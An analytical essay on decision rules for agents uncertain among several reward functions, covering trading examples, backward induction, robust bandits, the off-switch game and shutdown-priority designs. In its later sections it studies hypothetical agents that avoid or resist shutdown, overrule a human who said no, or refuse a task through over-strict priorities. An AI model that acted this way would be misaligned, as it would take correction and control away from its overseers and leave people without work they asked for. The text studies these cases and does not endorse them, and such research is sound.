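Elga would object that this makes Sally's choice depend on what she has already refused. The simpler rule of never taking anything worse than an option passed up has another problem. Suppose exactly one of R1 and R2 is right, R1 with probability w, and the agent learns which after swapping A for B. If R1 is right, A− is worth 9 and B is worth nothing, so the agent should take A−. But the rule forbids this because A− is worse than A, which the agent passed up, so the agent is left with B.

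Petersen's own rule handles this case if the agent expected the news, because a plan can specify a different choice for each result. The plan to take B and then swap it for A− only if R1 turns out to be right is worth 9w + 10(1 − w), which lies between 9.25 and 9.75 over the agent's range of w. Keeping A is worth at most 7.5, so the agent should choose a plan that may end with A−.

An observer who sees only the trades could easily misjudge this agent. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) studies when information arriving along the way could explain a series of actions. It calls a series apparently dominated if some other series, possibly chosen by lottery, does strictly better in every state of the world. Investing and then pulling back is apparently dominated by never investing, but suitable news in between can make it reasonable. So swapping A for B and then B for A− counts against an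 agent only if it learned nothing that could justify the second swap.

### Whether incomplete preferences fill in over time

If a decision rule takes past choices into account, each option the agent turns down gives it more to avoid later. Critics worry that after enough choices the agent will behave as if it had complete preferences, with no options left unranked. Petersen calls this trammelling. An agent that has complete preferences and maximises a single reward function has lost whatever caution the set of reward functions provided.

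Petersen argues that choosing an option doesn't mean coming to prefer it. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but both options were open to it at the start. Similarly, an agent that picks B from a menu of A, A+ and B might pick A+ if it faced the same menu again.

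A complete ranking also cannot always reproduce the agent's choices. Suppose we explain its willingness to take either A+ or B by saying that it considers them equally good. Now add B+, which is worth 1 under R1 and 11 under R2, making it better than B under both. If A+ and B were equally good, B+ would have to be better than A+. But A+ and B+ are also unranked, so the agent may take either.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had argued, together with David Lorell, that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. In the comments on Petersen's post, he objected that the rule only moves the problem to the beginning, because the agent picks one of its permitted plans at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. The other plans it could have chosen did not matter to him for practical purposes.

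Petersen and Wentworth seem to be answering different questions. Petersen is right that the agent never acquires a preference for B over A+, and that we can infer little from its choice about what it would do if it started again. But Wentworth's point matters for anyone who has to deal with the agent after it has chosen. Petersen's post is part of work on Thornley's proposal to use gaps in AI systems' preferences to keep them from resisting shutdown. Wentworth feared that such a system might settle at the start on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then protect that plan. Petersen agreed that having several permitted plans at the start isn't enough to prevent this, and said that other conditions in the proposal are also needed.

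Another commenter used trades like the one that leads to A+. An agent that foresees the chance to swap B for A+ will always give up its starting point, A, for B, even though it has no preference between the two, because it prefers A+ to A. An agent that never misses a sure gain is therefore less cautious, in the sense that it will leave its default whenever a good enough route leads away from it.

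The agent's preferences can become still more complete when it meets options it hadn't thought of. Suppose it swaps A for B without knowing that it will then be offered A−, which is worse than A. Petersen's extended rule tells the agent to refuse anything worse than an option it knew it could have had, so it must keep B, even though it doesn't rank B against A−. Petersen proves that this effect is limited if all the options divide into classes, where the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. The agent's choice then always stays open among at least as many options as there are classes.

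Sets of reward functions rarely meet that condition. For example, an option worth −1 under both R1 and R2 is worse than A and worse than B, but the agent can't compare A with B. The options then don't divide into separate classes, so the limit doesn't apply. Another of Petersen's results assumes only that preferences are transitive and that there are no chance events. If the agent can't rank any of the available options against each other, and none is worse than an option it has already met, it may choose any of them. In the trading example, memory rules out A− but can never require the agent to pick one of A and B over the other.

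### Losing by permission and losing by requirement

Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that an agent need not satisfy them to choose rationally with imprecise probabilities. In Bradley's later summary of their view, a decision rule may permit an agent to accept a sure loss but should never oblige it to. Hedden (2015) similarly argues that an agent can be rational even if it foresees that its choices will end badly.

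By this standard, E-admissibility and maximality pass in the trading example, because the agent could always have kept A or stopped at B. Rules based on worst cases can fail. In the running example, suppose an agent holds the hedge h, worth 0.4, and someone offers to swap it for the earlier ticket, which gives f or g on a coin toss. Γ-maximin requires the swap, because the ticket is worth 0.5 before the toss. Suppose that after the toss, someone offers a hedge worth 0.39 for whichever option the agent received. Γ-maximin requires this swap too, because f or g alone may be worth only 0.25. The agent ends up with 0.39 instead of 0.4, and the rule permitted no other choice at either step.

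Levi's security test requires the same two swaps, because both options are E-admissible at the second step and the worse hedge has the better worst case. E-admissibility alone would have let the agent keep f or g. If an agent using either worst-case rule looks ahead, it refuses the ticket and avoids the loss, but it ends up with 0.4 instead of 0.5.

One could instead deny that the agent should want the ticket. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defends an axiom on which an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Under maximality, the agent prefers neither f nor g to h, so it would have no reason to prefer the ticket. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and recommends giving up independence.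 That would remove the reason for the first swap, but the agent could no longer compare gambles by their expected values under each reward function.

Bradley and Steele's distinction between permitted and required losses is a reasonable test of whether a set of reward functions is coherent. If a rule permits a loss but doesn't require it, the agent can avoid the loss by remembering what it has given up, without changing what it values. A required loss is more serious because the agent can avoid it only by breaking its rule or by predicting its own behaviour and planning around it.

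The distinction matters less for judging caution. Suppose an agent accepts each permitted swap with a probability of one half, and the trader can repeat any offer the agent refuses. The agent then moves from A to A− after four offers on average. The trader can next offer an option worth −1 under R1 and 9 under R2, then one worth 8 under R1 and −2 under R2, and so on. No rule requires the agent to accept, but it loses another point under both reward functions every four offers on average, and its worst-case reward can fall without limit.

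## Planning over many steps with several possible reward functions

In the trading example, only the agent's final holding counted. An agent that runs a shop or manages traffic collects rewards along the way, and each action affects which choices it has later. The usual model of such a problem is a **Markov decision process**. At each step the agent picks an action, and the current state and that action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A **policy** specifies which action to take in every situation the agent may reach.

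With one reward function, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. With two, each policy has two expected totals, and the agent can use the earlier rules to choose among whole policies. It could also apply those rules to one action at a time, which is easier but can give a different result.

An invented two-step example shows the difference. In the first step, the agent chooses between a reward of 3 under R1 and 0 under R2, written (3, 0), and a reward of (0, 2). In the second step, the options are (2, 0) and (0, 3), whatever the agent chose first. The weight w on R1 again runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

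| First action | Second action | Total under R1 and R2 | Value at w = 0.25 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (5, 0) | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 5) | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

At the first step, (0, 2) is the better action when w is below 0.4. At the second step, (2, 0) is the better action when w is above 0.6. E-admissibility and maximality therefore permit both actions, but an agent that takes them ends up with (2, 2) when it could have had (3, 3). It favours R2 at the step where more reward was available under R1, and does the reverse at the other step. If the agent applies either rule to whole policies, it rejects (2, 2) and keeps the other three.

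Keeping a running total for each reward function would not prevent this. After taking (0, 2), the agent can reach (2, 2) or (0, 5), and neither is better at every w. As in the trading example, the agent has to remember the options it passed up.

### Calculating backwards from the last step

Comparing whole policies quickly becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. An agent that faces n successive decisions, with at least two actions at each, has at least 2^n policies, which is more than a million for 20 decisions. With a single reward function, the standard way to avoid listing them all is to work backwards. The agent finds the best last action in each state and records its value, then uses those values to find the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the first decision.

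*Dynamic Programming for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain* (De Cooman and Troffaes, 2005) examines which rules for sets still allow this. In its model, the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state, but the gains depend on an unknown state of the world. If we treat that unknown as the correct reward function, and the functions share a scale, the model describes an agent with a set of reward functions.

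Backward calculation now has to keep a set of policies at each state, because the rule may permit more than one. The agent combines each earlier action with every permitted continuation and applies the rule again to the resulting policies. De Cooman and Troffaes show that this method finds the same policies as comparing all whole policies directly, provided the rule meets two conditions. First, if the rule permits a whole policy, it must also permit the rest of that policy from any point the policy reaches. Second, removing rejected policies from the comparison must not change which of the others the rule permits.

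Maximality meets the first condition because adding the same early reward to two continuations does not change the difference between them under any reward function. A continuation that is worse than another under every reward function is therefore still worse as part of a longer policy. E-admissibility also meets the first condition, because a policy that is best under some reward function R must continue in a way that is best under R. With finitely many policies, both rules also meet the second condition.

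In the two-step example, the backward calculation keeps both (2, 0) and (0, 3) at the second step. It then attaches the first actions, compares all four totals and drops (2, 2). Without this second comparison, the agent would again be filtering actions one at a time.

De Cooman and Troffaes also suggest a convenient way to act on the result: in each state, the agent picks any surviving policy and takes its first action. The two-step example shows that this isn't safe unless the agent coordinates its picks. It could pick (0, 5) at the start and so take (0, 2), then pick (2, 0) at the second step, which produces (2, 2) again. An agent that sticks to the policy it picked at the start avoids this problem.

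Γ-maximin fails the first condition. In de Cooman and Troffaes's counterexample, adapted here to two reward functions and every mixture of them, a first action is worth (2, 0) under R1 and R2, and the agent then chooses between (0, −1) and (−2, 0). Considered alone, (0, −1) has the better worst case. But the totals for the whole policy are (2, −1) and (0, 0), so choosing (−2, 0) gives the better worst case overall. The loss of 2 under R1 only cancels the 2 already gained there, but a calculation that starts at the last step discards this option before including that gain.

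Interval dominance fails in the opposite direction. Suppose the first action is again worth (2, 0) and the agent then chooses between (0, 0) and (−1, −1). At the second step, the rule rejects (−1, −1). When applied to whole policies, it keeps the one with a total of (1, −1), because that policy can be worth 1 and the alternative, (2, 0), guarantees only 0. Working backwards gives the more sensible answer here, since (1, −1) is worse than (2, 0) under both functions.

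### When worst cases can be added up

Γ-maximin allows backward calculation if the worst case of a total equals the sum of the worst cases at each step. De Cooman and Troffaes note that much of the literature on worst-case planning seems to assume this implicitly. The equality holds, for example, if an opponent can choose a new state of the world at each step regardless of earlier states.

For reward functions, this amounts to assuming that a different function may be correct at each step. The running example shows how much that can cost when one function applies throughout (this repeated version is not in their paper). Suppose the agent chooses among f, g and h ten times, the rewards add up, and h is worth 0.4 each time. An agent that adds up worst cases takes h every time, because ten choices of h guarantee 4, while ten choices of f or g seem to guarantee only 2.5. But if the agent takes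 f five times and g five times, its total is

5 × w + 5 × (1 − w) = 5

at every w. The agent that chooses the hedge at each step therefore has a lower guaranteed total than one that alternates between two gambles.

Alternating hedges in the same way as the earlier coin toss between f and g, except that the agent gets both instead of one at random. Over many steps, an agent can often build a hedge out of actions that are one-sided when taken alone, so a good compromise policy may exist even if no single step offers a good compromise. This depends on the rewards adding up across steps, which may fail if, for example, R2 requires the agent to keep a promise every time.

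### Chance events along the way

In *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) extend the analysis to problems where chance events occur between decisions. They prove that backward calculation agrees with the comparison of whole plans exactly when a rule meets four conditions. Two are the earlier axioms that a rejected option stays rejected when options are added to the menu or when other rejected options are removed. The other two are, roughly, that the rule treats two plans alike after an event if they give the same results in every case that is still possible, and that a continuation it rejects after an event does not become acceptable as part of a larger plan.

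Maximality and E-admissibility meet all four conditions. Interval dominance and Γ-maximin fail the last one, and Huntley and Troffaes warn that working backwards with Γ-maximin can select a plan inferior to another available plan. Interval dominance is still useful as a first filter because it takes little computation, needing only the highest and lowest value of each option. If the agent works backwards with interval dominance and then applies a stricter rule, either maximality or E-admissibility, to the remaining plans, it gets the correct result for the stricter rule.

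Their theorem is about sets of probabilities, but the main step is simple when the probabilities are known and only the reward function is uncertain. If one continuation beats another under every reward function, then replacing the worse one with the better one after an event with positive probability improves the whole policy under every reward function. For E-admissibility, a policy that is best under R must continue in a way that is best under R after every such event.

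Their worked example is a walk in the Lake District. Taking a waterproof is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it doesn't, and leaving it behind is worth 5 or 20. The walker can first buy a newspaper with a forecast, which predicts rain with probability 0.6. The probability of rain is 0.7 after a rain forecast and 0.2 after a dry one. With these exact probabilities, the newspaper is worth buying if it costs up to 1.2.

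Huntley and Troffaes then allow a 10% chance that the weather and the forecast follow some unknown distribution. The walker starts with six plans. Working backwards with maximality leaves one sensible response to each forecast, so only three plans need comparing. If the newspaper costs less than 0.58, the walker should buy it and follow its forecast, and if it costs more than 1.58, the walker shouldn't buy it. Between those prices, maximality permits all three plans, including both ways of going without the newspaper, so it doesn't settle whether to buy one. The added uncertainty has replaced a single cut-off price with this range.

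### Policies that are best for some weighting

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning study the same structure under other names. They give an agent several reward signals, such as speed and safety, and look for a set of policies worth keeping. The **Pareto front** contains every policy for which no other policy does at least as well on all the signals and better on at least one. The **convex coverage set** contains at least one best policy for every weighted average of the signals. Roijers and colleagues (2013) describe both in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*.

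If the reward set contains every mixture of the signals, the Pareto front is the set of maximal policies, under the stricter version of maximality that rejects dominated options. The E-admissible policies are those that are best for some weighting. In the two-step example, (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5) are in both sets. In the original running example, h at 0.4 is on the Pareto front but is not best for any weighting.

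If the agent limits the weights it considers, maximality can rule out policies on the Pareto front. A policy worth (5, 0) and another worth (4.9, 1) can both be on the front, since each is better on one signal. But the first is better overall only when w, the weight on the first signal, is above about 0.91. If the agent allows no weight above 0.75, maximality rules out the first policy.

A coverage set can also be smaller than the set of E-admissible policies because it needs only one best policy for each weighting. In an invented problem with ten steps, the first step offers a reward of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the rewards double at each later step. Each of the 1,024 policies has totals that add up to 1,023, so none dominates another and all are on the Pareto front. All of them tie at w = 0.5, so all are also E-admissible, and working backwards eliminates none. Yet the two extreme policies,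 (1023, 0) and (0, 1023), are enough for a coverage set.

This saves a lot of computation, but it discards all the hedges, such as (512, 511). That does no harm if someone will choose the weights before the agent acts, and coverage sets are often computed for that purpose. If the agent has to act before the weights are chosen, it should not assume that the coverage set contains every reasonable policy.

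If an agent can randomise between policies, for example by tossing a coin at the start to choose which of two to follow, the expected totals it can achieve form a convex set. E-admissibility and maximality then permit the same policies, apart from ties and boundary cases, as they did when the menu included every lottery.

### Planning before the reward function is settled

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier studied cases where it is hard for people to state an exact reward function. They modelled these as Markov decision processes in which the rewards are known only to satisfy certain constraints. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), they call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for some reward function that fits the constraints. Despite the name, this is E-admissibility and not membership of the Pareto front.

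They used these policies to compute minimax regret. The best policy for any reward function that fits the constraints is nondominated, so an agent with the full list can find a policy's largest regret by comparing it with only the policies on the list. Their algorithm builds the list by repeatedly looking for a "witness", a reward function under which some new policy beats all those found so far.

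The full list can take a lot of computation to produce, so Regan and Boutilier also tested using only part of it. They found that a small subset greatly sped up the computation and gave a close approximation to minimax regret. In this method, the set of reward functions only determines which policies the agent compares itself with, and the agent then chooses by minimax regret. In the two-step example, it chooses (3, 3), which falls short of the best policy by at most 0.75, while (5, 0) and (0, 5) can fall short by 2.5.

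*Inverse Reward Design* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) was an influential early attempt to make an agent cautious about its reward function. It argues that because designers write reward functions with particular environments in mind, an agent should treat the function it is given as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent assumes that the designer chose a function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, and from that choice it infers a probability distribution over possible true reward functions.

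In their main illustration, a designer trains a robot to reach a target in a world of grass and dirt, then deploys it in a world that also contains lava. Because the training world had no lava, the designer's reward function gives almost no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. The robot draws several reward functions from its distribution and chooses the path with the best worst case among them, which leads it around the lava.

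The caution comes from that last step, which we can show by changing the planner in a made-up version of the problem. Suppose the short route has a reward of −4 and crosses lava, the long route has a reward of −6 and avoids it, and crossing the lava adds between −10 and 10 to the reward, with positive and negative values equally likely.

| Planner | Route | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Average the reward functions | Short | The lava adds 0 on average, so the routes are worth −4 and −6 |
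| Pick any E-admissible route | Either | The short route is best whenever the lava adds more than −2 |
| Best worst case | Long | The short route can be worth −14 |

All three planners have the same candidate reward functions, yet the averaging planner walks into the lava despite its uncertainty about lava's reward. Inferring the candidates is still necessary, because a planner that took the designer's function literally would have no bad case to guard against. But the candidates make a planner cautious here only when it focuses on the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had to choose a zero point for each sampled function, as any worst-case rule requires.

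### Worst-case agents that learn

More recent work tests worst-case rules on agents that choose repeatedly and observe the results, usually in a **bandit** problem. In each round of a bandit, named after slot machines, the agent picks one of several "arms" and receives a reward. A bandit has no changing states, so it is simpler than a full Markov decision process. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent built for such problems. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory in which an agent keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value across them.

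The theory differs from ordinary Γ-maximin in how the agent learns. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent doesn't discard the value it would have received in them, but carries it forward as a fixed amount attached to each hypothesis. Seidenfeld's coin shows why this matters (the calculation is not in the paper). After heads, ordinary Γ-maximin takes the payment of 0.05 instead of buying the ticket for 0.35. An agent that planned to buy either way, and still counts what it would have received after tails, values buying at

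0.5 × (w − 0.35) + 0.5 × (0.65 − w) = 0.15

at every w. On the same basis, the payment could be worth as little as −0.025. The agent therefore buys, as it planned to, and has no reason to avoid seeing the coin.

In one of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism sets new probabilities within these ranges in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first arm averaged 0.7 and the second 0.4 for a thousand rounds, and would end up with about 300 fewer points than if it had always picked the first arm.

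Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its rewards once the agent switched. That argument is reasonable if the agent faces an adversary, but weak if the mechanism is merely unknown, because the agent would then be ignoring the only information it has. They also acknowledge a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the second arm too. The Bayesian agents that did worse in this experiment started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities.

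In a second experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a reward more often. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm gives the reward more often, but keeps "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. The table compares its results with those of Bayesian agents that always pick the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret here is how far an agent's total expected reward falls below that of the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

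| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The worst-case rule protects the agent against a badly wrong prior, but it performs no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior. It also gives up a lot of reward when the world is probably safe. In a safe world, the worse arm earns 0.4 points less per round, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing it 99 times. If catastrophes occurred in 1.5% of runs and took away 1,000 points each, the Bayesian agent would lose about 15 points a run on average, less than the infra-Bayesian agent loses by being cautious.

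The prior also has to be very wrong for the Bayesian agent to fail. The reported regrets imply that the trapped arm has about a 1% chance of catastrophe each time it is chosen. At that rate, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives a reward more often will avoid the trapped arm if it gives the risky world a probability above about 4%. (The paper doesn't give this threshold or the estimate of average losses.) An agent could therefore be cautious in this problem by giving the risky world a modest probability and averaging as usual.

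### What a worst-case learner can guarantee

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) provides theoretical guarantees for learners of this kind. Each arm has a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, but the agent doesn't know which set belongs to which arm. In each round, the agent picks an arm and an adversary can choose any distribution from that arm's set. The agent can learn the sets, but it can't learn to predict which distribution the adversary will choose.

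One of Kosoy's examples is a program that sets the timing of a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fairly steady number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The program can learn the total number of trips. It treats the split as if an opponent chose it, and looks for the timings with the shortest waits in the worst case.

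Kosoy measures regret against an agent that knows the sets from the start and can guarantee the best worst-case reward. For a broad class of problems, the regret over N rounds grows at most in proportion to √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. Its bound after 10,000 rounds is roughly a tenth of its bound after 100. If there is a clear enough gap between the hypotheses, total regret grows only with the logarithm of N. These bounds also depend on the number of unknown quantities that describe the problem, and Kosoy shows that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

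A learner can have low regret by this measure and still miss a lot of reward. If the residents always went to the cinema, the program could keep its worst-case timings forever and have no regret, even though other timings would suit those residents better. The bounds are low partly because the standard is modest.

They also don't show how long the calculations take. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* describes a learner that runs efficiently (in polynomial time) and has regret of about √T over T rounds in the special case of linear rewards and ball-shaped sets of arms and outcomes. The paper also proves that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for them unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

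None of these learners is uncertain about what is valuable. Kosoy's agent knows its reward function but not which outcomes its actions will produce, and Aryal and colleagues' agent sees its reward after every round. An agent unsure whether R1 or R2 is right could use the same mathematics by treating the choice of reward function as the adversary's move. As with the simulated coin bets, however, it would need feedback about what it should value.

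The argument for ignoring an arm that keeps giving higher rewards is also weaker in that case, because it depends on an adversary being able to change the rewards at any time. If a person's values are fairly stable and they repeatedly report that one option is better, those reports are good evidence about which reward function is right, and ignoring them does not protect the person.

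## Deferring to a human when several reward functions remain

An agent that needs feedback about what to value can ask for it before acting. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide.

### Why an averaging agent defers

The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for the human but doesn't know U. If it defers, a rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. The robot compares two expected values:

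deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

best choice without deferring: max(E[U], 0)

Deferring can't be worse, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant, Rob, who is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. If Rob thinks every value of U from −40 to 60 is equally likely, booking has an expected value of 10. Asking Alice first is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that she agrees, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob is now 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel and still asks, but he gains only 0.5 by asking.

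An averaging agent usually behaves as if it were certain of a single mixed reward function. It doesn't here because Rob learns something about U from Alice's answer. If she answered at random, Rob would have no reason to prefer asking.

Mistakes matter more when the robot is already confident. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Suppose that in Neth's example Rob sometimes mishears yes as no and no as yes (the thresholds below are not in Neth's paper). When Rob is less sure, with a range from −40 to 60, it does better by asking and following the answer it hears than by booking outright, unless it mishears more than 31% of the time. With a range from −10 to 90, an error rate of just over 1.2% is enough to make booking outright better. At that rate, Rob might still listen to Alice's answer,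 but it would book the hotel even if it heard a no. Neth notes more generally that a robot can value learning from people without deferring to them.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the robot and the human have the same information. A robot may then avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome, and some obvious remedies make this worse.

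Neth also doubts that a robot would always value learning. The exact updating that Good's theorem assumes can take an impractical amount of computation. Agents that use sets of probabilities may also avoid information, as in Seidenfeld's coin example. That objection is weaker if the human never errs and asking doesn't reduce the reward. Deferring is then at least as good as either acting or doing nothing under every reward function, so it is unanimously optimal, and E-admissibility, maximality and Γ-maximin all permit it. The objection is stronger when asking reduces the reward, or when nobody knows how reliable the answer is, as with the adviser in the earlier example of dilation.

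### When asking costs a little

In an invented example, an action gives a reward of 1 under R1 and −10 under R2, and doing nothing gives 0. The human knows which function is right, but consulting them reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent defers, it gets 0.9 under R1, because the human allows the action, and −0.1 under R2, because the human stops it.

If the reward set contains only R1 and R2, E-admissibility permits acting, which is best under R1, and doing nothing, which is best under R2. It forbids deferring, which, like h in the running example, is a hedge that is best under neither function. The same would happen if deferring reduced reward by any amount, because under each function the agent could avoid that loss by going straight to the right choice.

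Adding mixtures can change this, depending on whether they represent beliefs or further candidates. If w is the agent's degree of belief that R1 is right, the expected values are

acting: 11w − 10

deferring: w − 0.1

Deferring is better than doing nothing when w is above 0.1 and better than acting when w is below 0.99. All three options are therefore E-admissible if the set contains every w from 0 to 1.

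The mixtures may instead be compromises that the human might actually hold. A human whose reward function gives R1 a weight of w allows the action only if 11w − 10 is at least 0, so w must be at least about 0.91. Whatever w is, the agent would do 0.1 better by making the human's choice without asking, so deferring is never optimal, however many compromises the set contains.

The table compares the earlier rules. Averaging treats every member of the set as equally likely.

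| Rule | Only R1 and R2 | Every degree of belief | Every compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Act or do nothing | Any of the three | Act or do nothing |
| Maximality | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| Levi's two steps | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Γ-maximin | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Minimax regret | Defer | Defer | Defer |
| Averaging | Defer | Defer | Do nothing |

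An agent using Γ-maximin gives up a possible gain of 0.9 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. Letting it choose lotteries over the options wouldn't help, because any lottery that includes some chance of acting or deferring has a negative expected value under R2. An agent that does nothing by default, and departs from that only when every reward function favours doing so, also never defers. In this example, both rules keep the agent at its default and so prevent it from deferring, even though deferring also sounds cautious.

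A minimax-regret agent defers because deferring can fall short of the best choice by only 0.1, compared with 1 for doing nothing and 10 for acting. The averaging agent doesn't ask in the last column because the human would refuse under most of the compromises, and the gain from the rare approvals is smaller than the penalty for asking.

What the mixtures represent matters even more when w is narrowed to between 0.25 and 0.75. If they represent beliefs, deferring is worth at least 0.15 and acting at most −1.75, so deferring is best under every member of the set, and every rule in the table selects it. If they represent compromises, every possible human would refuse the action, doing nothing is best under every member, and every rule selects doing nothing.

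### Learning from someone who makes mistakes

Benavoli and colleagues also model how the robot forms its beliefs. A human sends the robot a record of their choices between options, and the robot uses it to infer a probability distribution over the human's utility functions. The robot then recommends a new option to replace the one the human would otherwise take. It can carry out the recommendation, keep the human's option or defer to the human.

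In the basic model, the human has one utility function and errs at random, more often when two options are close in value. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human reports honestly, that communication is free, and that the robot knows how noisy the human's choices are. They prove the following results.

| Human | Robot certain of the utility function | Robot uncertain of it |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
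| Sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if what the human knows outweighs their errors |

A robot must be uncertain about the utility function to defer to a fallible human, but uncertainty isn't sufficient. If communicating lowers utility, a robot that is certain of the utility function never defers, even to a human who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep supervising a robot not to penalise it for asking.

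They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility function and 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the function never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference. The simulations use the model's assumptions about human error, so they test whether approximate calculations are good enough, but not whether real people fit the model.

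### When the human can't rank the options

The human may have two utility functions that rank the options differently. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a human who is made to choose anyway weighs the two functions, with a weight that varies from one choice to the next. The human may then pick the first option on Monday and the second on Tuesday without making a mistake. A robot that assumes a single utility function treats the reversal as an error. If the robot is also certain of that function, it never defers.

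Benavoli and colleagues find the same fault in the usual way of training language models on human preferences, because annotators have to pick one of two answers even when they can't rank them. They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable and having the machine learn several utility functions.

They then claim that deferring to a human who never errs is never dominated, meaning that no alternative has a higher expected value on both functions. They assume that the human keeps the existing option unless the new one is better on both, but under that assumption the claim seems false. Suppose the new option is equally likely to change the human's two utilities by 3 and −1 or by −1 and 3. The human keeps the existing option in either case, so deferring gains nothing, while taking the new option without asking gains an average of 1 on each function.

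The problem also arises without those extreme possibilities. If the two changes are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1, deferring gains about 0.91 on each function on average, while acting still gains 1. Neither calculation is in the paper. The proof compares deferring with getting the better value on each function separately, but the human has to accept or refuse the whole option.

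The human in these examples leaves the default only when all the reward functions favor doing so, while the robot averages over what it doesn't know. The robot therefore has a reason to overrule someone who has made no mistake by their own standard. Letting people report that options are incomparable tells the robot more accurately what they want, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will leave the decision to them.

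### Giving shutdown priority

A designer might want a machine to accept shutdown no matter how much it expects to gain by continuing. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Benavoli and colleagues describe each option by whether the machine obeys the human's order and what it does about the task. They assume that preferences about the task don't depend on preferences about shutdown, so the two values add up. No fixed value for shutting down can work, because it would have to outweigh every possible gain from the task when the human orders a shutdown, and be outweighed when the human wants the machine to continue. The value must therefore depend on the order, so that the machine gets a bonus for obeying.

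The bonus also has to exceed anything the machine could gain by disobeying. If each task can bring a gain of up to 5, a bonus of 20 is enough for three tasks but not for five (these figures are invented). Since the number of tasks has no limit, Benavoli and colleagues replace the bonus with a **lexicographic** rule, under which the machine first compares options by whether they obey the human, and considers the task only if they tie. One advantage is that nobody needs to put obedience and the task on a common scale.

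Giving one goal strict priority causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else and refuses to drive to fetch coffee because any drive could kill someone. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the machine to stop, as a pilot can take over from an autopilot. But the same problem could arise if a robot's off switch is slightly unreliable. If testing the switch always made it a little more reliable, a robot that put obedience first would keep testing it and never start its task.

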